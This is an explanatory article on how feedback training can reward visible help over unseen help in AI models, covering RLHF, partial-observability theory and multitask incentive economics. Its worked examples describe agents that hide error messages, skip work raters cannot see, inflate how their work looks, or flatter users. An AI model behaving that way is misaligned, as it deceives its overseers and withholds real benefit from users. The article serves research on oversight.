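# Preference for visible over invisible helpfulness in feedback-trained AI models

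## What visible and invisible help are, and how feedback trains a model

AI assistants such as chatbots and coding agents get much of their behaviour from feedback training. People, or programs standing in for them, score a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Graders can reward only what they detect, so this training may push models toward visible help, such as long explanations and polished reports, and away from help that nobody sees.

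Suppose the owner of a web shop tells two coding agents, models that edit software for users, that the export button produces an empty file. The first agent repairs the button and writes a full page on the cause, the repair and the tests that now pass. The second repairs the button, writes two lines about it, and also fixes a log in the same code that grows without limit and would have filled the server's disk next month, taking the shop offline. The second agent helps the owner more, but the added benefit is an outage that never happens. Somebody who scores both sessions the same afternoon will probably miss it, unless they read every changed line and work out what the extra ones are for.

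A *grader* here is whatever produces the training score: a person who rates outputs (a *rater*), a model that predicts raters' choices, a language model prompted to judge outputs, or a suite of automatic tests. A real benefit is *visible help* if the grader can notice it when giving the score, and *invisible help* if the grader does not notice it then. Visibility depends on who is grading and when. A rater who skims the session would miss the log repair, but a test that runs the server through a simulated month would detect it.

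| | The grader notices a benefit | The grader notices no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is real | Visible help: the export button works again, with a clear account of the cause | Invisible help: the disk never fills up |
| The benefit is absent | Empty show: a claimed speed-up that never happened | Wasted work: the agent reshuffles code to no purpose and earns no credit |

Deception produces empty show, because the grader comes to believe in a benefit that does not exist. Flattery usually belongs in the same cell, but its score comes from the rater's pleasure at hearing agreement or praise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the chatbot endorsed a user who reported feeling like a god and a prophet. A model can prefer visible help without deceiving or flattering anyone. Every sentence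 on the page about the export button can be true and useful, so a check for false or fawning statements would find nothing wrong. Any loss would come from the log repair that the agent did not make.

Invisible help takes several overlapping forms. The clearest is prevention. When it works, the problem it guards against, such as an outage, never happens, so the grader has to imagine that problem to give credit for preventing it. Restraint and omission leave even less evidence. A model can skip a paragraph the reader did not need, decline to add a feature, or leave a working file alone, and the output does not show that it made the choice. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject gives an invented comparison in which the annotator prefers an answer about Paris that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower to the single word "Paris". Whether the additions help depends on what the person wanted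 to know. A grader that scores longer answers higher than their content warrants has a length bias.

Maintainable, secure code benefits people the grader never meets. A clean design helps the next programmer who has to change the code, and a fixed security hole helps when an attack fails, usually without anyone hearing of it. The benefits of sound pension advice may take decades to appear, but a rater has only minutes to judge it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this difficulty in building InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. The researchers first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would later use the text. They instead asked about content raters could identify in the text itself, such as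 violence or insults to a protected group.

Benefits to third parties, such as the web shop's customers, are even harder to reward through feedback, because those people take no part in the exchange. InstructGPT's raters judged answers to prompts that other people had written, so even the user was absent from the rating. Ouyang and colleagues warned that raters could misunderstand what a prompt's writer meant.

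Visible help is no less valuable than invisible help. The page about the export button lets the owner check the diagnosis, catch a wrong assumption and brief another programmer later. If the agent repairs the log fault without saying so, the owner cannot review the change, and if it breaks something they will not know where to look. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical study of raters who see only part of what happened, closes with the hope for evaluators who can observe the full state of the environment. For the web shop, the best agent fixes the log fault and mentions it in a sentence, which makes invisible help visible with almost no effort. That works less well when the help consists of leaving something out, since a model cannot describe an omitted paragraph without putting much of it back. Explanation can also become wasteful, a problem the same study calls overjustification.

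### How feedback training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to the language model GPT-3 across a broad range of written requests. Lambert treats their recipe as canonical.

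Feedback training begins with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. The model produces two or more outputs for each prompt, and a rater judges which are better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The data covered about 33,000 prompts.

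A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns these comparisons into scores. It assigns each output a number $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two sessions have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the higher-scoring session is 73% with a gap of one point and 88% with a gap of two. If two sessions differ only in the log repair and nobody notices it, raters will choose each session about half the time. The fitted gap will then be zero, and training will not reward the repair. If raters choose the session with the full-page report 73% of the time, the report adds one point to that session's score.

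Raters can't score the millions of outputs that training uses, so developers fit a *reward model*, a language model modified to return a single number for a prompt and an output. They train it to score the outputs that raters chose above the ones they rejected, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula above. Lambert points out that this one number has to cover honesty, tone, format, length and taste, among other things. In the InstructGPT work, the reward model predicted its own raters' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as those raters agreed with one another (72.6%). It therefore reproduced the raters' judgement well, including their blind spots. A reward model processes the lines that a rater skipped, but training gives it no basis for rewarding them, except where they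 tend to accompany something that raters liked.

The 2017 robot experiments include a small, clear example of a reward losing a quality that raters cannot see. The standard versions of those tasks subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. A person watching a clip cannot see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because it did not represent what a human supervisor would prefer. They made the change to clean up the benchmark and did not study its consequences, but it removed gentle movement, which had been part of the designers' goal, from the reward.

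In the last step developers train the *policy*, which is the model itself viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ drifts from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. Developers need a constraint like this because the reward only approximates what they want. Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong player on a reward model that had learned only from comparisons gathered early on. The player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys. The flaw in that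 reward came from stale data rather than a rater's limited view, but optimisation can exploit either kind of flaw.

Newer methods change parts of this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), skips the separate reward model and uses the comparisons directly to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use at a large laboratory. AI judges replace the human rater with a prompted language model. Lambert estimates that this costs less than a cent per judgement, compared with a dollar or more for a person. Rubrics break the judgement into written criteria, and *A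 Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Automatic tests use a program to judge answers, for instance by running unit tests on code or checking a mathematical answer symbolically, as *Relax* (2026) explains.

Changes to the grader matter most for visibility. DPO and GRPO are different ways of learning from a score or a comparison, and neither helps a grader notice more. (They are not perfectly neutral. *OR Else* (2026) cites earlier work that found GRPO's arithmetic biased toward longer answers, so a model can grow wordier even if no grader prefers length.) AI judges, rubrics and tests do change what gets noticed, and can increase or reduce it. Lambert thinks AI judgements are less noisy than human ones but more biased. If so, any preference for visible help would reach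 the model as a more consistent signal. He reprints a rubric for a request about museum exhibits in which one of the ten criteria rewards leaving out irrelevant detail, so a rubric can credit omission if its writer thinks of it. Tests also check only what their writer thinks to include, so a test of the export button passes whether or not the log is repaired. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward.

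### Three claims to keep apart

The worry about visible help bundles together three claims:

- Graders reward visibility. Of two outputs with equal real value, they give the higher score to the one whose value shows.
- Training transmits this. Models that learn from such scores produce more visible help than they did before.
- Invisible help shrinks. The same models produce less of it than they would have without that training.

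Evidence that graders reward visibility is much the easiest to get, and it does not establish that invisible help shrinks. Transmission can fail, because the penalty for drifting is strict or because other training outweighs the raters' taste. And even when transmission succeeds, invisible help may stay where it was. The mathematics of the standard objective shows why. As Rafailov and colleagues set out, the policy that maximises it is

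$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Two answers with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. Training doesn't directly favor or disfavor a benefit that the reward ignores, but the benefit can become more or less common depending on whether the answers that provide it tend to earn high or low rewards for other reasons.

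Suppose half of a model's answers contain visible help and half contain invisible help, and that the reward makes answers with visible help four times as likely relative to the rest. Visible help then rises from 50% of answers to 80%. The share with invisible help depends on how often the two occurred together at the start:

| In the starting model, the two kinds of help occur | Answers with invisible help, before | After |
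|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly apart (10% of answers have both, 10% neither) | 50% | 32% |
| Mostly together (40% have both, 40% neither) | 50% | 68% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern follows from the formula. Invisible help shrinks if it competes with visible help, for example when an agent spends its limited time writing a long report. It grows if both depend on the same skill, since an agent that understands the code well enough to explain the bug clearly is also more likely to find the growing log. Which of these happens in real models has to be tested, and the answer may differ between a chatbot's answers and an agent's code.

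Anyone testing for shrinkage also needs a measure other than the grader that supplied the training score. For example, raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that feedback training had made the model worse on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the training repaired much of the damage but hardly changed the raters' preferences, so their scores had barely reflected the loss. The case is only an analogy, because those benchmarks test separate skills, not unseen benefits inside an answer.

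## Theory of feedback from raters who see only part of the work

A rater who tries the repaired export button and reads a two-line summary has to guess at the rest of the session. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues model that guess and work out how it affects training. Earlier theory assumed that raters see the whole session. If they do, and they choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every session up to an added constant, which is enough for training to find the best policy. Lang and colleagues keep the formula and the unlimited comparisons but assume the rater sees only part of the session.

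In their model a session $s$ is the full sequence of states that the environment passes through, such as the condition of the web shop's server after each command. Its true return $G(s)$ adds up everything in the session that matters to the rater, seen or unseen. The rater gets only an observation $O(s)$, for example a log file. From it they form a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each session $s'$ that might have produced that log, and they value the log at the average worth of those possible sessions. The learning algorithm ignores all this. It treats the rater's choices as those of somebody who saw the whole session, and so it infers the *observation return*:

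$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Training then optimizes the policy for average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, although the designers wanted to optimize it for average $G$, written $J$. The same substitution happens in DPO.

Two sessions that look the same to the rater always get the same $G_{\text{obs}}$, so an unnoticed log repair again earns no extra credit. This is true even though the shop owner in this model wants the server to stay up and thinks about what the agent may have done out of sight.

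### Two errors and a theorem

The rater can err in either direction. The *overestimation error* of a session is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max\left(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\right), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\left(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\right)$$

Invisible help is work with a large underestimation error, at least when the rater is sceptical. Suppose the log repair is worth 10 and the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent made such a repair. They credit the agent with 1 and miss the other 9. An owner who puts the chance at 90% misses only 1, but would also credit 9 to an agent that never touched the log. A higher estimate reduces the credit withheld from an agent that made the repair, but increases the unearned credit given to an agent that didn't by the same amount, so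 the two errors always add up to 10, the full value of the repair.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* names two ways for a policy to exploit these errors, each relative to the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error, and it looks better to the rater (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$).
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error, and it is truly worse (lower $J$).

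Deceptive inflation requires no intent. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, told the podcast host Filan (2024), in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, that the definition deliberately leaves out what the agent knows or plans, because trial and error is enough to find behaviour that misleads a rater. The second name, overjustification, comes from psychology, where a reward can displace a person's own motivation for a task. The paper illustrates it with a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps, but spends the whole hour on the old work. The advisor is better informed, but the project suffers. Informing a rater without harming the work is not overjustification, so the term would not apply to the web shop agent that mentions its log repair in one sentence.

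The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which a trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and that training finds a policy that is optimal for the return inferred from unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that this policy is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy it is compared with does not look optimal to the rater.

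The proof uses the identity $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$, which holds for any session and therefore for a policy's averages. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its average $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ is larger. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher than the best policy's, or its underestimation error must be lower. The first case is deceptive inflation, because the policy also looks better. The second is overjustification, because the policy is also worse.

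That argument does not depend on human beliefs, or even on training. It holds for any score that departs from true value, including one from an AI judge or a test suite. Emmons had the same intuition in his conversation with Filan, and expected the trade-off wherever something maximises how good the world looks to a person. But because the theorem is so general, it cannot be used to estimate how often apparent and true value differ, only to classify the failures that result when they do.

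### A quiet installation

The paper's most useful example of invisible help is an agent that has installed Python and may then install NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. The ordinary command prints nothing if it succeeds and an error message if it fails. A verbose setting prints a long log that the rater would rather not read. Skipping NumPy also prints nothing, so a rater who sees no output can't tell whether the agent installed NumPy or never tried.

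In simplified numbers, let NumPy be worth 10 and let the verbose log cost 2. The rater reads silence as "installed" with probability $p$. If failures are rare enough to ignore in the averages, the three options compare like this:

| | True value | How it looks at $p = 0.5$ | How it looks at $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Install with a verbose log | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 5 | 9 |

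At $p = 0.5$ the verbose log looks best, so training produces an agent that advertises its work, which lowers the true reward by 2. At $p = 0.9$ silence looks better than the verbose log. Skipping and a successful quiet installation tie at 9, but an attempt occasionally ends in a visible error message and skipping never does, so training produces an agent that skips. Quiet installation is truly the best option, but no value of $p$ would make training select it, because skipping always looks the same as a quiet success and carries no risk of a visible failure.

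A wiser rater would not necessarily help. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues let the rater choose in any way at all, without requiring the choices to rest on beliefs or averages. In their example, the best action usually looks the same as an inferior one but occasionally leads to a visibly different outcome. Whatever scores the rater gives to these two appearances, training picks an action other than the best one.

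The paper's own NumPy figures are smaller and include failures. A success is worth 5, a failure subtracts 1, the verbose log subtracts 1, and half of all attempts succeed. From the point when Python is in place, a quiet attempt is actually worth 2 on average, a verbose attempt 1.5 and skipping 0. To a rater who takes silence as success 10% of the time, they look worth −0.25, 1.5 and 0.5, so the verbose attempt ranks first. At 90%, they look worth 1.75, 1.5 and 4.5, so skipping ranks first by a wide margin. Skipping overtakes the verbose attempt at 30%.

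At 90% trust, the paper's results table marks skipping the installation as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, a result that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. An agent that skips does nothing to justify its work, but it meets the definition of overjustification because it leaves no good work for the rater to underrate. Its underestimation error is therefore zero, while the best policy, quiet installation, has an average error of 0.25. A fall in underestimation error can thus mean either that an agent has started to show its work or that it has stopped doing the work that raters fail to see. The benefit is lost only in the second case, because an agent that shows its work with a verbose log still installs NumPy.

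In the paper's other example, training discourages an agent from stopping when it should. The agent has installed graphics-card drivers and may try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on those cards. A success is worth 10 and a failure is worth −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6. If an attempt has only a 10% chance of success, it is worth −3.5 on average, so the agent should stop, which is worth 0. But stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure. A rater who is 90% sure that the agent is hiding a failure values that log at −5.4, which is worse than the −3.5 for an open attempt. Training then produces an agent that runs an installation that will probably fail, because a visible attempt shows the rater that the agent isn't hiding one.

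Training can still select work that raters underrate if the alternatives look worse. In another appendix example, the best action looks worse than it is, but training still selects it. In a variant, the best action looks the same as a disastrous one, and training selects the second-best action instead. Whether training preserves invisible help depends on what the rater might mistake it for as well as on how much of it the rater misses.

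### What feedback cannot reveal

Part of the problem is that the algorithm wrongly assumes the rater sees everything. An algorithm given the rater's beliefs could sometimes correct for this. In the simplified example, suppose it is told that the rater reads silence as "installed" half the time, and has learned from other comparisons that skipping is worth 0. The rater values silence at 5, so the algorithm can solve $0.5x + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$ and conclude that a quiet installation is worth 10. Emmons explained to Filan that this correction requires values for individual states. An algorithm that only ranks whole sessions will never rank unseen good work clearly first, but one that works out which states made the sessions good can pursue those states without wasting effort on display.

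Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. They used the model's formulas to compute a synthetic rater's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sessions, fitted a reward to those probabilities, and found the best policy for that reward. One learner was set up as if the rater saw everything, and the other was given the rater's exact beliefs.

| Task | Rater's belief about a silent log | Learner that assumes full sight | Learner that knows the beliefs | Truly best |
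|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% "installed" | Installs with a verbose log | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% "installed" | Skips | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% "hidden failure" | Tries openly | Stops | Stop |
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% "hidden failure" | Tries and hides errors | Tries and hides errors | Try openly |

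The learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases, while the ordinary learner found it in none. In both NumPy cases, the first learner recovered exactly the invisible help that ordinary training lost. These runs check the algebra and show that a correction can work in principle, but they involve no people or language models, and they assume the rater's beliefs are known.

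The failure in the last row occurs because a successful CUDA installation prints the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average of the values the rater places on these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the weights are equal, a rater who values both at 10 makes the same choices as one who values success with error messages off at 110 and success with them on at −90. An algorithm that infers the second set of values will hide errors, even with a perfect model of what the rater believes.

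A second theorem describes every such case. Unlimited feedback fixes the true return up to a constant and a remainder that the paper calls the *ambiguity*:

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The first set contains every change to the values of sessions that cancels out in all the averages the rater forms. The second contains every change that could come from giving each state a value and adding those values up over a session. A change in both sets alters what the rater wants without altering any of their choices. More comparisons from the same rater will never detect it, so feedback cannot recover some differences in value.

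Identical logs do not always create this problem. In the NumPy example, quiet success and skipping produce the same log, but the ambiguity is zero because other sessions determine the value of the states involved. Emmons told Filan that, as a rule of thumb, feedback has to cover outcomes in sufficiently varied proportions. If the rater's beliefs always mix two outcomes in the same ratio, no calculation can separate them. In the third row of the table, the learner chooses correctly even though the CUDA task still has ambiguity, and the paper attributes the correct choice to luck.

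When the ambiguity is zero, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. The hard part is getting the beliefs even roughly right. Later work, such as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), addresses this problem.

### How far the argument reaches

The theory predicts that optimising appearances will favour policies that inflate or advertise, but not how large the loss will be. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the main theorem as an inequality, in which the trained policy's true loss is at most its gain in evaluation error. If raters never misjudge a session by more than 1 point, training on their judgements can therefore cause a loss of at most 2 points. The inequality gives no minimum loss. Filan suggested looking for a theorem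 linking better information to less deception, but immediately saw that this would be difficult because some information is far more useful than other information. Knowing the exact shade of a robot's arm is worthless to a rater, while knowing whether the robot hurt somebody may be worth a great deal.

Real training also stops short of the optimum that the theorem describes, because it penalises drift from the starting model. Suppose a model starts by choosing the three NumPy options equally often, and we apply the previous section's formula for the penalised optimum to the simplified numbers, with $\beta = 2$. At $p = 0.5$, quiet installation and skipping each fall from 33% of sessions to 15%. At $p = 0.9$, they each rise to 38%. Quiet installation becomes more common in the second case because the rater judges silence favourably and the penalty keeps skipping from displacing it. The choice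 of $\beta$ is arbitrary, but the example shows that moderate training on a trusting rater's judgements can make invisible help more common.

The model also holds the rater's belief fixed while the policy changes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves in an appendix that $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ if the rater knew exactly which policy had produced a session and reasoned perfectly about it. Single sessions would still get the wrong score, but the errors would average out. For example, a rater who knows that half of an agent's silent logs hide a successful installation values every silent log at 5, which is too low for half of them and too high for the rest. The paper calls this case unrealistic, which seems right, since raters compare outputs from a model that is still changing during training.

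Good calibration alone is not enough either. Emmons gave Filan the example of a robot that cleans in a room without a camera. Even if the owner has an accurate general idea of what happens there, the robot still gains by carrying out a clean porcelain plate to show them, at the risk of dropping it.

Filan also pointed out that the rater's belief shapes the policy, and the policy determines whether the belief is correct. In the simplified NumPy example, only a suspicious rater can be right. If the rater trusts silence more than 80% of the time, training produces an agent that skips the installation, so silence never means "installed". If the rater trusts it less, training produces an agent that writes verbose logs, and there are no silent sessions that could prove the rater wrong. The stable outcome is the agent that writes verbose logs, which loses 2 points out of 10.

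Filan described overjustification as a drawback of caution for people who have good reason to worry about deception. Emmons agreed and did not consider it a new danger. He argued that the incentive to show off good work counteracts the incentive to hide bad work, and that the extra evidence may help raters give correct feedback early in training. On this view, some preference for visible help is acceptable in exchange for oversight. The argument is sound, but it covers only help that an agent can display. In the CUDA example, overjustification led to a pointless installation.

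### Fit to language models

The theory suits coding agents better than chatbots. Emmons pointed out in 2024 that someone who asks a chatbot who the first president of the United States was sees the entire exchange. He expected hidden work to matter more as models browsed pages and wrote code that their users never read. But even a fully visible answer can have unseen effects, and *RLHS* (2025) criticises the theory for considering the user's welfare only during the interaction, which would leave out later harm such as the web shop's disk filling up a month afterwards.

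Many raters can see the whole output but lack the time or skill to judge it. Emmons told Filan that such limits were part of the motivation for the work, but that the paper proves nothing precise about them. An unread line differs from a hidden one because the rater can choose to read it. The model also omits the limits on the agent's own effort, so a verbose log annoys the rater somewhat but takes no time away from the agent's other work. And it assumes the agent has complete knowledge of the environment, whereas a real coding agent may not know that it has prevented an outage.

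A larger gap is that what the rater sees in the model depends only on the state of the environment, never directly on what the agent tells them. Language models can report what they did. If the reports were true and raters believed them, one sentence would replace the verbose log and the tax would almost disappear. But an agent that skipped NumPy could write the same sentence. Reports help only to the extent that somebody can check them, or that the agent is honest for reasons other than its score. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave this problem out.

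They also concede that real people judge a few features they care about, such as whether the package works, rather than forming probabilities over complete histories of a computer system. The theorem still holds, since its proof works for any score, but the specific thresholds do not, so we should not expect a real agent to switch from advertising to skipping at 30% trust.

One experiment with language models resembles the underestimation half of the theory. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a side test in which the researchers trained a model on true correctness, rewarding right answers to questions and programs that passed every test. The model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had not been trained to explain itself, and its unconvincing explanations led people to mark themselves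 unsure. The test measured how better work affected approval, whereas the theorem concerns how training on approval affects the work. It therefore supports the premise that raters underrate quality they can't see, but leaves open whether training on their approval would have removed that quality.

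## Theory of effort that is measured and effort that is not

The model behind the NumPy example sets no limit on the agent's effort. Real agents have limited time and text, so writing a page of explanation may leave too little of either to fix a bug. Economists studied this trade-off in human jobs long before anyone trained a chatbot. In their multitask models, an employer pays a worker who has several duties but can measure only some of those duties.

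### A bonus for test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected the bonus to make teachers drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and good speech and writing.

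In the model, a teacher enjoys working up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how those hours divide among tasks. On a fixed salary, the teacher works those hours and splits them as the school asks. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, the teacher moves every hour to drilling, because time spent on discussion earns no bonus. If discussion is essential to the school, the best bonus is zero, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They think this explains why home renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality.

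The extreme result depends on an hour of one task being a perfect substitute for an hour of the other. In the more general case, with an exact test and a teacher who does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ is the value to the school of a little more teaching of basic skills, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more teaching of higher-order thinking. $C_{12}$ measures how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other, and $C_{22}$ measures how quickly the untested task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. If $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ all equal 1, the best bonus rate is 1 when the tasks don't affect each other ($C_{12} = 0$). It falls to 0.5 when each task makes the other harder ($C_{12} = 0.5$) and rises to 1.5 when each makes the other easier ($C_{12} = -0.5$). A strong reward for measured work can therefore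 help or harm unmeasured work, depending on how the two interact.

In another of their examples, which resembles the web shop's growing log, factory workers paid per item may neglect the machines they share, because the damage shows up later and isn't counted in anyone's output. Employers can respond by giving maintenance to somebody else. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the other tasks in a second job with weak ones. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from pay for performance to non-financial instruments such as job design.

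### From workers to AI systems

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply this reasoning to rewards for AI. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward it for making room for other drivers. As the car gets better at the first task, it may get worse at the second. They suggest that designers may need to weaken the reward for speed, and sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

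Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that a worker arrives with interests of their own, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer. But the designer can only supply that goal as a reward, and the reward leaves things out. People can also fill gaps in an incomplete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a person and a robot carrying boxes across a room under terms that mention only boxes. If there is a vase in the path, the person walks around it, because the law, their reputation and their conscience supply the missing term. The robot has no such term and ignores the vase.

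The fixed salary also works because the teacher already has some motivation to teach well. The nearest equivalent in AI training is to withhold a reward and leave the model's earlier habits alone. This protects invisible help only if the model was already providing it. A language model may have some of these habits before feedback training starts, because it has read a great deal about vases and careful programmers.

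Designers could also make a reward coarser instead of dropping it. In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, Saeedi and Shourideh (2026) study an agent that divides its effort between productive work and window dressing, which improves the measured result but adds no value. Under some conditions, the best rating gives a single grade to all results at one end of the scale. If the highest scores mainly reflected polish, for example, a cap on scores could remove the incentive to add more. Visible help has value, however, so capping the reward for it would also lose some of that value.

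In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a machine that pursues only its stated goal. People care about several attributes of the world, but the goal includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the machine optimises the goal until it can make no further progress, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could still reduce it to increase an attribute that the goal includes.

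One of their examples is a recommendation system with four equally valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best mix gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, each of those rises to about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. Revenue and engagement together rise from 10 to 14.1, so someone who watched only those two figures would see progress.

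The loss in that example is limited because the neglected attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that in other cases the loss can be arbitrarily large. This requires that pushing the world too far in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. An agent that only skips a useful repair effectively stops at zero, because it leaves the owner no worse off than having no agent. An agent that saves effort by writing insecure code can do much more damage.

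Their main remedy is for a person to regularly revise the goal so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. The model assumes that this person sees the full state of the world, including what the goal omits. The theory covers any benefit the reward leaves out, visible or not, but without that assumption the remedy works only for benefits that somebody eventually notices. A developer who discovers that an agent neglects security can add security to the reward, but will not make a similar change after an outage they never learn was preventable.

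### A fixed budget of effort

Most trained models presumably fall somewhere between the mover who walks around the vase and the robot that ignores it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, represent this range with a single number, $\lambda$. In their model an output has $N$ separate qualities, such as accuracy or security, and quality $i$ has true worth $w_i$ per unit. The grader measures only $K$ of them. Effort improves each quality with diminishing returns, and all of it comes from one fixed budget. The agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities, with weights

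$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the grader measures quality } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the weight of quality $i$ in the training score. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent would pursue true value alone, and at $\lambda = 1$ only the score. Wang and Huang assume that $\lambda$ lies strictly between the two.

They prove in Proposition 1 that such an agent puts less than the ideal effort into every unmeasured quality, provided that both the ideal plan and the agent's plan give it some effort, and that the total value is lower as a result. The agent gives each unmeasured quality only a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its proper weight, and gives every measured quality a larger fraction. If an unmeasured quality still received its ideal effort, every measured quality would therefore have to receive more than its ideal effort,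 and the total would exceed the budget.

Suppose an agent has one unit of effort to divide between two equally valuable qualities. For the web shop, these could be repairing and explaining the export button, which the grader measures, and searching for other faults, which it doesn't. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, and let all the weights $w$ and $r$ equal 1. The agent's weights are then 1 and $1-\lambda$, and it does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights.

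| $\lambda$ | Effort, measured / unmeasured | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 80% / 20% | 0.894 | 0.447 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 99% / 1% | 0.995 | 0.100 | 1.095 |
| 1 | 100% / 0% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

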